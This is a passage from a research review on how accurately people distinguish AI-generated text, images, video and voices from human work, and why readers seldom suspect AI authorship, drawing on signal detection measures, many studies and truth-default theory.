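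Accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 50% to 100%, and many of these figures come from a single judge. The only English texts were academic peer reviews, which one undergraduate classified with 99.8% accuracy. The average is therefore weak evidence of how well people judge the English news, marketing and social media posts used in most of the other research.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Accuracy |
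|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman | 4,600 participants | Personal profiles | 50–52% |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 participants | Texts in ten genres | 59% |
| Joos and colleagues | 214 LinkedIn users | Original and AI-edited posts | 63%, recalculated as above |
| Russell and colleagues | 4 people with little or no experience of AI writing | Articles of up to 1,000 words | 52.5% |
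| Russell and colleagues | 5 selected writers, editors and teachers | The same kind of articles | About 90% each, over 99% by vote |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 language-technology specialists | Mostly pairs of texts | 87.6% |

The largest difference is in who judged the writing. In the study by Russell and colleagues, readers without AI writing experience saw the same first batch of articles as the selected readers and did little better than guessing, so the articles can't explain the gap. They also rated their confidence in their answers at 4.03 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.39 for the selected readers.

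Using AI isn't enough to make someone good at recognising its writing. One of the four inexperienced readers used chatbots every day but worked in finance. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 people with a background in machine learning or at a large technology company, all of whom had used language models. Each read research abstracts and said whether they were human-written, AI-edited or fully AI-generated. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), when guessing would give 33%. They recognised only 3 of the 33 fully AI-generated abstracts, although these came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

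People who work with language professionally also vary widely in how well they detect AI writing. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 translators three Italian short stories, two of them by ChatGPT-4o. The average result was inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators told the AI stories from the human one. Experience of editing AI prose probably helps more than general skill with language. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that feedback on one's mistakes can also help. But six of the ten experienced recruits in the study by Russell and colleagues failed to qualify, so individual talent or attention must matter too.

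#### Length and genre

Longer texts should be easier to classify, because they give a reader more chances to notice signs of AI writing. If every passage provided independent evidence of equal strength, d′ would grow with the square root of the length. A reader with a d′ of 0.5 on a 200-word text would have a d′ of 1 on an 800-word one, and accuracy would rise from 60% to 69%. Akpinar and colleagues asked their model for abstracts of 150 to 200 words, while the AI articles in the study by Russell and colleagues averaged roughly 600 to 800, so length may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

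Text length can't explain much of the remaining variation in accuracy. The oral surgeons in Ramos's review read manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right only 54% of the time. The inexperienced readers did badly on the same articles that the selected readers found easy. A longer text seems to help mainly people who already know what to look for.

Genre has a large effect on how accurately readers detect AI writing, but there is no simple rule about which genres are hardest. In a 2024 experiment listed by Wang and colleagues, 203 people judging human and GPT-3.5 writing were right about 57% of news texts and 78% of social media comments. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that factual and structured formats were easier to judge than more complex genres. But the specialists tested by Wang and colleagues had trouble with encyclopedia articles. One judge scored 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia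 texts, while accuracy on Vietnamese news was 80.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data included so much of it.

#### One text or two

Most of the judges in the study by Wang and colleagues saw two texts together and knew that exactly one was human-written. This is easier than judging a single text, because the reader needs only to decide which of the two seems more AI-like and doesn't need a fixed standard. In the signal detection model:

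accuracy on single texts = Φ(d′ / 2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a given point. The first formula assumes no response bias. A reader with a d′ of 1 correctly judges about 69% of single texts and 76% of pairs. An accuracy of 87.6% on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 1.63, or about 79% accuracy on single texts. The conversion is rough because the 87.6% is an average over very different datasets, a few of which did not use pairs.

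Wang and colleagues showed judges single texts rather than pairs for only two datasets. Accuracy was 80% for Russian academic summaries and 50.1% for Arabic tweets. The tweets were also very short and covered four dialects, so it is hard to tell how much the format affected accuracy. For some texts, the format made no visible difference. Judges of Chinese student essays were right 97% of the time even when a pair could contain two human essays or two AI-written ones.

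People on the web normally see one text without a human version to compare it with, so the single-text results are closer to everyday reading.

#### How the writer used AI

Many experiments use a short, plain prompt, which tends to produce the most recognisable AI style. Wang and colleagues had their judges write new prompts describing the faults they had noticed, such as a lack of specific details or a formulaic structure. The same judges' accuracy on the resulting texts dropped to 72.5% across 13 datasets. By the same rough conversion, 72.5% on pairs is about 66% on single texts, not far above the 59% that ordinary readers achieved in the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues. Paired texts and simple prompts could therefore explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies.

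Vaguely asking a model to hide its AI style may not make its writing harder to recognise. Joos and colleagues used four prompts and found that participants recognised 38.7% of posts made with "Refine this post", but 44.6% of those made with a prompt that included "make it not sound like AI". They recognised posts most often (48.6%) when the model had also added a new idea. Participants recognised 48.9% of posts edited by Claude and 37.2% of those edited by the much smaller Gemma model, so a more capable model doesn't always leave fewer traces.

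The selected readers in the study by Russell and colleagues were harder to fool. Paraphrasing GPT-4o's articles sentence by sentence made almost no difference to how well these readers detected them. The researchers then turned the readers' explanations into a guide to AI style and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it. Four of the five readers still caught at least 86% of the resulting articles, but the fifth, who had already missed most of the articles o1-pro wrote without the guide, caught none.

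Many people who pass off AI text as their own don't try to disguise it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters were good at identifying AI-written answers to online surveys, most likely because the respondents hadn't tried to disguise them.

The less consistent style of AI-edited text probably contributed to the low detection rate in the LinkedIn experiment. Shan and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only measures of style could separate fully AI-generated text from human text with over 90% accuracy, except when the text came from GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, where accuracy was 79%.

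### What experienced readers look for

Russell and colleagues asked their readers to explain every decision in a paragraph, then sorted the explanations by the cues they mentioned. The most common were:

| Cue | Share of explanations | What the readers associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Favourite words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Set patterns such as "not only ... but also", and lists of exactly three items |
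| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Faultless grammar, with few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, unsurprising writing with little humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound alike and match the article's own style |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant detail |

No single cue is enough to tell AI writing from human writing. Some people use words like "crucial" too, and when selected readers mistook a human article for AI writing, 31% of their explanations cited vocabulary. Inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any unusual or fancy word as a sign of AI, while the selected readers knew which words the models overused.

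The five readers also relied on different cues, which helps explain why their majority vote was so accurate. Only one commented on invented names, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included the name Emily or Sarah. Another focused on whether the quotations sounded natural, and a third on the flow and level of detail.

Judges in the study by Wang and colleagues noticed some of the same differences across nine languages. Human texts had more specific names, dates and places, more cultural detail, and more variety in length and mood. AI texts were often divided into bullet points and sometimes contained words from another language. The bullet points may have made the test artificially easy, because the human texts could have lost their formatting when researchers collected them. Someone comparing two finished web pages might not have that clue.

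Cues also go out of date as models change. The reader who was fooled by o1-pro's articles had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and those articles contained both. They also tended to quote real people, so looking for invented people with names like Emily or Sarah no longer helped much. The other selected readers adapted by looking more closely for signs of human writing, such as a reporter's habit of repeating "says" where AI tends to use "notes" or "explains".

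Neither Russell and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested models from 2026, so their accuracy figures may not hold for current text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of 971 out of 973 texts, which shows that newer AI writing still contains detectable patterns. But software can pick up patterns that no person would notice, so experienced readers may not be able to do the same.

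## How well can people tell synthetic images, video and voices from real ones?

By late 2024, people were on average about as poor at detecting synthetic images, video and sound as at detecting synthetic text. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% (95% interval 48.9% to 62.1%), which is not clearly better than guessing.

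| Medium | Pooled accuracy | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |

These intervals are too wide to rank the four media reliably. The audio average comes from only eight results and could be well below 50% or above 80%. A second calculation in the same paper, based on odds ratios, put detection at 39%. The paper's literature search ended in October 2024, before the release of Veo 3, Sora 2 and ChatGPT's current style of image generation.

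### Images

A newer meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still pictures of faces. It combined 51 experiments with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%. That is close to the earlier figure for images but, unlike that figure, was reliably above chance. People did better on real faces than on fake ones, and results varied a lot between studies.

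#### Faces that look more real than photographs

People have mistaken some AI faces for real ones more often than chance would predict. In 2022, Nightingale and Farid found that people often failed to tell synthetic faces from real ones and rated the synthetic ones as more trustworthy. In 2023, Miller and colleagues found that people judged some AI faces, especially White ones, to be human more often than they did photographs of real people. Kim and Kim (2026) describe both findings in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* and call the second "AI hyperrealism".

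Averageness is a likely reason people take these faces for real. The faces came from generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes pictures and another classifies them as generated or as training photographs. The first program does best when its pictures stay close to what is common in those photographs, so its faces tend to have typical proportions and few odd features. People generally find average faces familiar and pleasant, even when they have never seen them before. They may take that familiarity as a sign of a real, trustworthy person, while a real photograph with a crooked nose or harsh lighting looks slightly wrong. The effect may be stronger for White faces because the training photographs contained more of them.

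If this is right, people who see hyperrealistic faces do notice a difference between the synthetic and real ones, but they misinterpret it and tend to judge the synthetic faces as real more often than the real ones. Their d′ is therefore below zero, whereas it would be about zero if they noticed no difference.

#### Newer generators are not always harder

Kim and Kim's own experiment found no sign of hyperrealism. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits. Half were photographs from a public collection, and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Participants were right 85.2% of the time on average. Their average scores for real and AI portraits almost exactly match the human scores in the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 described earlier, so the two papers probably use the same human data and should count as one result.

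In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), by contrast, 165 people averaged only 54%. They also judged mostly simple portraits, and they took 7.3 seconds per answer, over twice as long as Kim and Kim's participants typically needed. But Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, using pictures from the generator Midjourney, whereas Kim and Kim had each generator describe a real portrait and then draw a new one from that description. Many of Kim and Kim's participants said the AI portraits looked like paintings, and phone users who said they had looked at texture scored four percentage points higher than those who didn't, other things being equal.

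Recruitment may also explain some of the gap. Kim and Kim's test was a game that people shared online, which probably attracted players who already thought they were good at telling synthetic from real.

Detection depends on the generator, even within one test. Phone users in Kim and Kim's study caught 88.3% of the Imagen 3 portraits but 79.9% of the ChatGPT-4o ones. The generator also matters for images other than faces. Högemann and colleagues tested pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors in 2025, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports that overall accuracy was moderate but fell substantially for images from the more advanced models.

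#### Age and device

Older people did worse in Kim and Kim's study, particularly on phones. Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.23 on computers, or about 24 and 9 points over a 40-year age difference. The decline was steeper for portraits from ChatGPT-4o, the more convincing generator, than for those from Imagen 3.

Among phone users, women in their 60s scored 16 points lower than men of the same age, although men and women did not differ reliably overall. Computer users showed no such gap, but few of them were that old.

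Computer users scored an average of 3.65 points higher than phone users. Small screens hide fine detail, which may well explain the gap. However, participants chose their own device, so computer and phone users of the same age may also differ in other ways.

### Video

Two papers from 2026 tested people on fakes made with older tools. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), 365 Americans watched one of four versions of a seven-and-a-half-minute lesson about viruses. The researchers asked viewers only afterwards whether they thought the video was digitally altered. Of those who saw the original recording, 14% said yes, compared with 32% when AI had replaced the presenter's voice, 42% when it had replaced the face and 54% when it had replaced both.

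The paper appeared in March 2026, but the experiment took place in September 2023, with a tool that produced faces only 256 pixels wide. Almost half the viewers therefore failed to flag a fairly crude fake after watching it for several minutes. Viewers seem to have reacted to visible faults of any kind. In another experiment by the same team, 63% correctly said "altered" about a real recording to which the researchers had added a faint ghost image without using AI.

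Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, paid American crowd workers in October 2025 to judge whether 96 videos were real or fake. The videos came from two research collections, published in 2022 and 2024. Workers mistook 22.5% of the real videos for fakes in each collection. They missed 37% of the fakes in the older collection, where the typical clip lasted 56 seconds, and 55% in the newer one, where the typical clip lasted seven seconds.

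Ten workers judged each video, and taking a majority vote made detection worse. The vote identified 56% of the fakes in the older collection and only 28% in the newer one. Voting helped the selected readers of AI articles because they were usually right, but it gives the wrong answer when most people misjudge a video.

People do better when the person shown is familiar. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 people aged 21 to 40 short clips of public figures, with sound. Participants correctly identified 79% of the real clips and 72% of the deepfakes. They could consider whether a politician would say such a thing, and some may have seen the clips before, since the researchers took them from sites such as YouTube. Participants were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real clips, although they misjudged the deepfakes more often.

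#### Sora 2, Veo 3 and their successors

The best evidence on recent tools comes from *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking or glaciers melting. Half of the clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, with a d′ of 0.66, and they showed almost no bias towards answering "real" or "AI-generated".

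The weakest quarter of participants averaged 45% and the strongest 82%, but most of that gap is probably luck, because the test had only 18 clips. If everyone had the same 62.5% chance of being right on each clip, the weakest quarter would still average about 48% and the strongest about 77%. Some real differences remain. Older participants did worse, and those who used AI tools more did better. Participants had little idea beforehand of how they would rank. Those who ended up in the weakest quarter had expected to get 59% right, and those in the strongest had expected 64%.

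Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, compared three ways of making a video with AI. Their 87 participants were right 60% of the time overall. They detected 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had made from a written description, 49% of the real clips that Wan VACE had extended beyond the original frame, and 79% of the clips in which LTX Video had animated a still picture. There were only six clips of each kind, and each kind came from a different model, so it is unclear whether the technique or the model explains the differences.

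People don't reliably recognise AI-generated video made by animating a still picture. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested clips from nine generators, which continued the scene from the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other crises. Twenty reviewers recognised 60% of the clips as AI-generated. The detection rate was 76% for OmniWeaving, an open model, and 65% for a version of LTX, but 45% for Kling and 41% for Seedance 2.0, both closed commercial systems. The reviewers also mistook real crisis footage for AI in 23% of judgments, which matters if the footage is evidence of an attack or flood.

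The table below compares the video tests by d′. The values are calculated from each study's overall detection and false positive rates, counting "don't know" and "uncertain" answers as not flagging the video, except for Xue and colleagues' value, which is their published average.

| Study | Type of AI video | AI videos flagged | Real videos flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegmann and colleagues | Synthetic face and voice, 2023 tools | 54% | 14% | 1.18 |
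| Soprano and colleagues | 2022 collection, longer clips | 63% | 23% | 1.10 |
| Soprano and colleagues | 2024 collection, short clips | 45% | 23% | 0.64 |
| Chen and Goh | Deepfakes of public figures | 72% | 21% | 1.40 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | 62% | 37% | 0.66 |
| Liang and colleagues | All nine generators | 60% | 23% | 1.01 |
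| Liang and colleagues | Seedance 2.0 only | 41% | 23% | 0.51 |

Even for Seedance 2.0, reviewers were more likely to flag a fake clip than a real one. For someone who doesn't favour either answer, a d′ of 0.51 corresponds to about 60% accuracy. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that their participants tended to assume clips were AI-generated, but the averages don't support this, since fewer than half of all answers were "AI". Participants showed this tendency only with nature scenes, where they mistook just over half of the real clips for AI.

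Liang and colleagues' reviewers may have had an advantage over ordinary viewers because each judged about 2,700 clips on average, which is a lot of practice, even without being told the answers. About 90% of the clips were AI-made, but that probably affected the reviewers' d′ less than the practice did. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues varied the share of fabricated speeches in five experiments with 2,215 participants and found no significant effect on how well people told fabricated speeches from real ones (*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*).

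### Voices

A voice clone is a synthetic voice that copies a particular person. Whether it sounds artificial is a separate question from whether it sounds like that person. Someone who gets a call in a colleague's cloned voice may notice a slightly metallic tone but blame the phone line, without doubting who is speaking. A generic AI narrator can sound perfectly human without resembling anyone.

According to Sarfraz and colleagues, a 2025 study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that people took a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. That figure should be compared with how often people recognise two genuine recordings as the same speaker, which they don't always do because a voice sounds different with mood, health and microphone. If listeners matched genuine recordings 90% of the time, for example, a clone would pass for the speaker nearly as often as the speaker's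 own recordings.

People don't reliably notice when a voice is artificial. In Wegmann and colleagues' experiment, replacing only the narration raised the share of viewers who said "altered" from 14% to 32%, a d′ of about 0.6. In Soprano and colleagues' study, workers missed 45% of the videos in which only the sound was fake in the newer collection, and 28% in the older one. Workers who did flag these videos often misidentified what was fake. In the older collection, they blamed the picture alone 72% of the time and the sound alone about 1% of the time.

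In 2024, Groh and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting fake political speeches voiced by text-to-speech software than those voiced by an actor. All these voice tests used systems from before 2026.

### How the test changes the score

Researchers who remove flawed items make the test harder. Xue and colleagues screened their AI clips for realism, tested 58 AI and real clips on 100 people, and used the results to choose the final 42. The designers working with Sarfraz and colleagues made several versions of each video and kept the best. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, had people judge nearly everything their generators produced, which may be one reason d′ was higher in their study.

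Clips from the same generator also vary in how convincing they are. Of Liang and colleagues' 16,038 AI clips, 633 fooled all five people who judged them. If each generator's clips had been equally convincing, only about 150 would have done so by chance. People who want to deceive can generate 20 clips and post the most convincing one. Tests with screened items are therefore a better guide to how well people detect careful fakes, while tests with unscreened items better reflect the mass-produced videos that accounts post without much checking.

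Scores also depend on which real items a test includes. Participants in Sarfraz and colleagues' study correctly identified only 48% of the real nature clips, so a test with more nature footage and fewer film scenes would have produced a lower score with the same AI videos.

Low picture quality hides the evidence that people look for. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020), average detection of fake faces ranged from 37.0% for small images with no feedback to 86.7% for large images with feedback on each answer. Participants' experience with AI also varied, so resolution accounts for only part of that range. Hasan and colleagues isolated the effect of resolution better by showing the same five-second clips in high and low resolution. Higher resolution raised the human AUC by more than eight points. AUC is the probability that a random fake gets a more suspicious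 rating than a random real clip (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). These were group ratings, so the gain for an individual viewer may differ.

Platforms compress uploads to save space. This removes fine texture, which probably makes fakes harder for people to spot. Compression can also make real footage blocky, which might lead more people to mistake it for fake.

The effect of viewing time is harder to judge from these studies. Workers in Soprano and colleagues' study did better on long clips than on short ones, but the long and short clips came from different collections with different kinds of fakes. Participants in Sarfraz and colleagues' study could replay clips freely and still detected fewer than half of those made with Veo 3. Extra time presumably helps only when a clip has a visible fault.

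Xue and colleagues and Sarfraz and colleagues also removed the sound, although Veo 3 can generate speech and background noise. It isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the scores. Wegmann and colleagues found that a synthetic voice made a synthetic face easier to detect, but in Soprano and colleagues' study, workers most often missed fakes in which both the sound and the picture were false. This may be because a voice and lip movements made together match, whereas changing only one can put them out of sync.

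## Why do people rarely suspect AI in everyday reading?

Nobody asks people to look for AI in their everyday messages, so those who could recognise some AI writing may never try. One explanation is truth-default theory, which Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, developed to explain why people believe lies.

### Truth-default theory

Levine writes in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion. They accept a message without considering whether it is honest. A trigger might be a known motive to lie, strange behaviour, a claim the listener knows to be false, or a warning from someone else.

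Levine demonstrates this on the reader in *When to believe lies*. He mentions that he wrote a book about the theory, then points out that most readers won't have wondered whether this was true until that sentence. Most will still believe it afterwards, a tendency psychologists call truth-bias. It appears even in lie-detection experiments, where people know that some statements are false. Across hundreds of these experiments, people were right 54% of the time on average, and they did better on honest statements than on lies.

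Levine considers the default useful because most people are honest most of the time. Their honesty is a weaker reason to assume that a person wrote a given message. Someone can send an AI-written thank-you note and mean every word, so people could write far fewer of their own messages without becoming less honest.

*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI and misinformation. It predicts that people will treat undisclosed AI text as human writing unless something triggers suspicion. A mention of AI is predicted to make them more critical, though many will still lean towards believing that a person wrote the text.

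### Messages with no stated source

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested these predictions, although it was not designed to test Levine's theory. In November 2024, 647 American adults imagined receiving one of four emails from someone called Alex: a thank-you from a close friend, a nanny's application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT-4o had written all four, and the researchers had edited them minimally. After reading the email, some participants learned something about who wrote it before rating Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Others rated Alex straight away. The survey's title and instructions did not mention AI.

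| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be either Alex's work or a chatbot's | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The scores are averages of the ten ratings, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. People who knew nothing about the author rated Alex as highly as people who believed that Alex had written the email alone. They would probably have minded AI use, since the group that knew about it gave far lower ratings. Ratings also fell when participants learned only that the email could be AI-written, which suggests that the possibility had not occurred to most people in the no-information group. However, raising the possibility could itself have hinted that AI use was likely, which may explain some of the fall.

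Zhu and Molnar estimated how strongly participants suspected AI by assuming that an unsure person averages the two possible impressions, weighted by their probability:

p = (impression if human − impression if unsure) / (impression if human − impression if AI)

This gives a probability of about 19% that a chatbot wrote the email. Zhu and Molnar consider that too trusting, because 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But 46% is the share of people who used AI at least once, not the share of messages written with it. On average, participants had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16% of days, and they presumably wrote some messages unaided on those days too. An estimate of 19% therefore seems reasonable, or even high.

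The participants with no information are the ones who seem too trusting. Given the margin of error, their average could be at most 0.08 below that of the group who believed Alex wrote the email. By the same formula, that corresponds to at most 6% suspicion.

*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment, run seven months later with 654 new participants, that gave the same result. The experiment used a social media post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. Participants who had no information about the source assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) similarly reports that participants in a 1,500-person experiment did not suspect AI in professional-quality public health messages without a disclosure.

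Participants in Zhu and Molnar's experiments may have been more trusting than they would be in real life. The scenario told them Alex had sent the email, and people usually accept the premises of an imagined situation. The experiments also compared only entirely human writing with entirely AI-generated text. Some participants may have assumed Alex had used AI to fix the grammar and not been bothered by it. A study by Glikson and Asscher, which Zhu and Molnar cite, found that people judged AI-assisted apologies less harshly when the sender had used AI only for translation or grammar.

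#### Possible reasons for the lack of suspicion

Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to explain why people rarely suspect it. Molnar's essay *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* reports that people who used AI at least every other day judged known AI use slightly less harshly than others did, but were no more suspicious when they had no information about the author. Zhu and Molnar suggest that being fooled may teach people more than using AI does. Few people have received a convincing personal message and later found out that a chatbot wrote it.

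It may also be that people would rather trust a sender wrongly than accuse one wrongly. This could explain why ratings stayed fairly high when the source was uncertain. It explains the no-information group less well, because people who had already considered AI and given Alex the benefit of the doubt would have had little reason to judge Alex more harshly when reminded of it.

People may also avoid suspecting AI because they want to think well of their friends and colleagues. Participants guessed that 34% of the people close to them had ever used AI for messages, compared with 42% of the general population. But they did not consistently suspect strangers more, as this explanation would lead us to expect. The implied suspicion was 18% for the friend and 20% for the colleague, compared with 24% for the nanny and 14% for the data analyst, who were both strangers. With only about 40 people per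 scenario in each group, these figures are too imprecise to rule out a small difference.

Suspicion is more common in some settings. Molnar told Dolan that detecting AI use is now part of the job for most university instructors, and that some see AI in writing that may be entirely human. Molnar's team is testing whether high stakes, such as grades or hiring decisions, and bad personal experiences make people more suspicious.

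### What a warning changes

A warning could make people better at telling AI and human messages apart, or only readier to answer "AI".

The small experiment by Kober and colleagues (2026), mentioned earlier from Ramos's review, suggests that a warning greatly improves detection. Participants exchanged messages with an AI or a human experimenter, and their accuracy was 85% with a warning and 52% without one. However, the sample was only 21 women. If all 21 contributed to both figures, the 95% intervals are roughly 65% to 95% and 32% to 71%, so they overlap. If the researchers split the women between the two conditions, the intervals are wider still. A person in a live chat can also test a suspicion by asking an odd question, which someone reading an article cannot do.

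Köbis and Mossink found no clear improvement in 2021, when they tested people on poetry by GPT-2, a much older model. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) found in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* that warnings about AI reduced trust in the content but did not significantly raise accuracy. A warning may therefore be more useful in a conversation than for a finished text, but two small and very different experiments are not enough to establish this.

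Being sceptical of a text's claims doesn't necessarily help readers recognise that AI wrote it. Rządeczka and colleagues gave 99 Polish students a GPT-4 dialogue in which an AI assistant offered advice on exercise and mental health. Students who were more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge found the pseudoscientific versions of the dialogue less credible, but were no better at identifying AI as the source. Overall, 28% of the students thought the conversation was between two people.

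Truth-bias also seems to carry over only partly to judgments about AI. Levine has never found a bias towards answering "lie" in lie-detection experiments. When researchers ask people whether something is AI-generated, some groups favour "human", including the LinkedIn users described earlier, but participants in the video test by Xue and colleagues showed almost no bias either way. The evidence that people assume content is human-made by default is therefore stronger when nobody has mentioned AI than when they are asked about it directly.

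### Cues that mislead

When people do wonder whether AI wrote something, they often rely on the wrong signs. In experiments by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman on dating, job and home-rental profiles, participants were barely more accurate than chance but tended to agree with each other. They associated first-person pronouns, mentions of family life, informal language and correct grammar with human writers, according to Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023). These signs were unreliable because a model asked for a dating profile also writes "I", mentions relatives and sounds friendly.

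Because readers rely on the same signs, their mistakes are easier to exploit than random ones would be. A program can learn to predict which profiles people will judge to be human, and someone can then generate many profiles and keep those with the highest predicted scores. Hancock warned that text optimised in this way could seem "more human than human". Readers would then be wrong more often than if they had guessed, as with the hyperrealistic faces.

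Beliefs about these signs also change. Participants in Jakesch's experiments linked correct grammar with human writers, whereas the experienced readers in the 2025 study by Russell and colleagues took faultless grammar as a sign of AI. A reader who learned from early chatbots to look for mistakes would now probably mistake polished AI prose for human writing.

#### Fluency and quick judgments of credibility

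Processing fluency, or how easily people take in a message, may also make readers less likely to suspect AI. People tend to like things that are easy to process and can mistake that ease for truth or familiarity, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *Beauty Is Human*. AI prose is usually clear and grammatical, so it may gain credibility in the same way. The general effect is well established, but its role in keeping readers from suspecting AI is mostly inferred. Zhu and Molnar, for example, did not compare smooth and awkward versions of the same email.

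Readers also decide what to trust by things other than the wording. In 2008, the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that features of a medium prompt quick rules of thumb for judging credibility. A video may seem credible because it resembles seeing an event directly, and a post because many people have liked it. If he is right, the portrait and biography of the South Florida Standard's invented editor could have made readers trust an article before they read it.

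Sundar also described a "machine heuristic", the assumption that computers are objective. Researchers have often tested the effect of naming AI as the source, and Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which it lowered ratings of paintings, music and news headlines. These results are evidence against a general trust in machines, but they don't show what happens when readers see a human name on AI content. Zhu and Molnar changed what participants knew about the author and left out bylines, portraits and like counts, so their experiments can't show how much those features matter.

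### Liking a work and crediting a person

People are more likely to think that a person made a picture if it is their favourite. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test from autumn 2024, in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. AI had made 26 of the pictures. The median score was 60%. After the test, participants named a favourite. Among the 9,152 who had also judged the source of their favourite, 76.6% called it human-made. Other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time.

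The difference appeared for all 50 pictures and was similar for AI and human ones. Even people who strongly disliked AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for the people who liked AI art most. The people who disliked AI art were more likely to believe that a person had made the AI picture they chose.

These results can't show whether liking a picture makes people think a human made it, or whether thinking a human made it makes them like it more. Participants named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they may have chosen among those they already thought were human-made. They may also have wanted their answers to be consistent. A third factor, such as a sense that the artist intended a particular effect, could have made people both like a picture and think a human made it.

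Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before judging who wrote each one. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to answer "human". This shows that the link between ratings and "human" answers doesn't depend on people stating their view of the author first, though a private guess made while reading could still have affected their ratings. In an earlier study of 65 people by Chamberlain and colleagues, the link was the same whether people rated images first or judged their source first, with the order set at random. This makes a simple order effect less likely but leaves the cause open.

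If liking a work does make people think a human made it, the AI works that people enjoy most would be the least likely to arouse suspicion. To test whether liking has this effect, researchers would have to change how much people enjoy a work without changing anything that might suggest who made it. For example, they could point out to participants that their enjoyment comes from something incidental, such as a good mood, and see whether the link between liking a work and attributing it to a human weakens.

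### When book buyers voice suspicion

Amazon reviews show how often readers bring up AI without a researcher asking about it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, from September 2026, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books. Only 4.4% of the reviews suggested that AI had written the book.

The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and at most 5.7% in each of the other seven categories. Excluding the generative AI books, it was about 3%. The 35.1% comes from 13 of 37 reviews, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 51%, before accounting for the reviews covering only nine books.

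A book's subject may make dissatisfied readers think of AI and blame it for weak writing. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about formulaic text. In other cases, several reviewers of the same book independently pointed to specific evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who didn't seem to exist. Gardening books had the second-highest rate, although their subject is unrelated to AI. Their reviewers mentioned invented authors, AI-generated pictures and suspected ghostwriting.

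Books about generative AI may also contain more AI-written text. Many are self-published, and the study did not establish who or what wrote any of the books. The high rate could therefore reflect accurate detection, the influence of the subject, or both.

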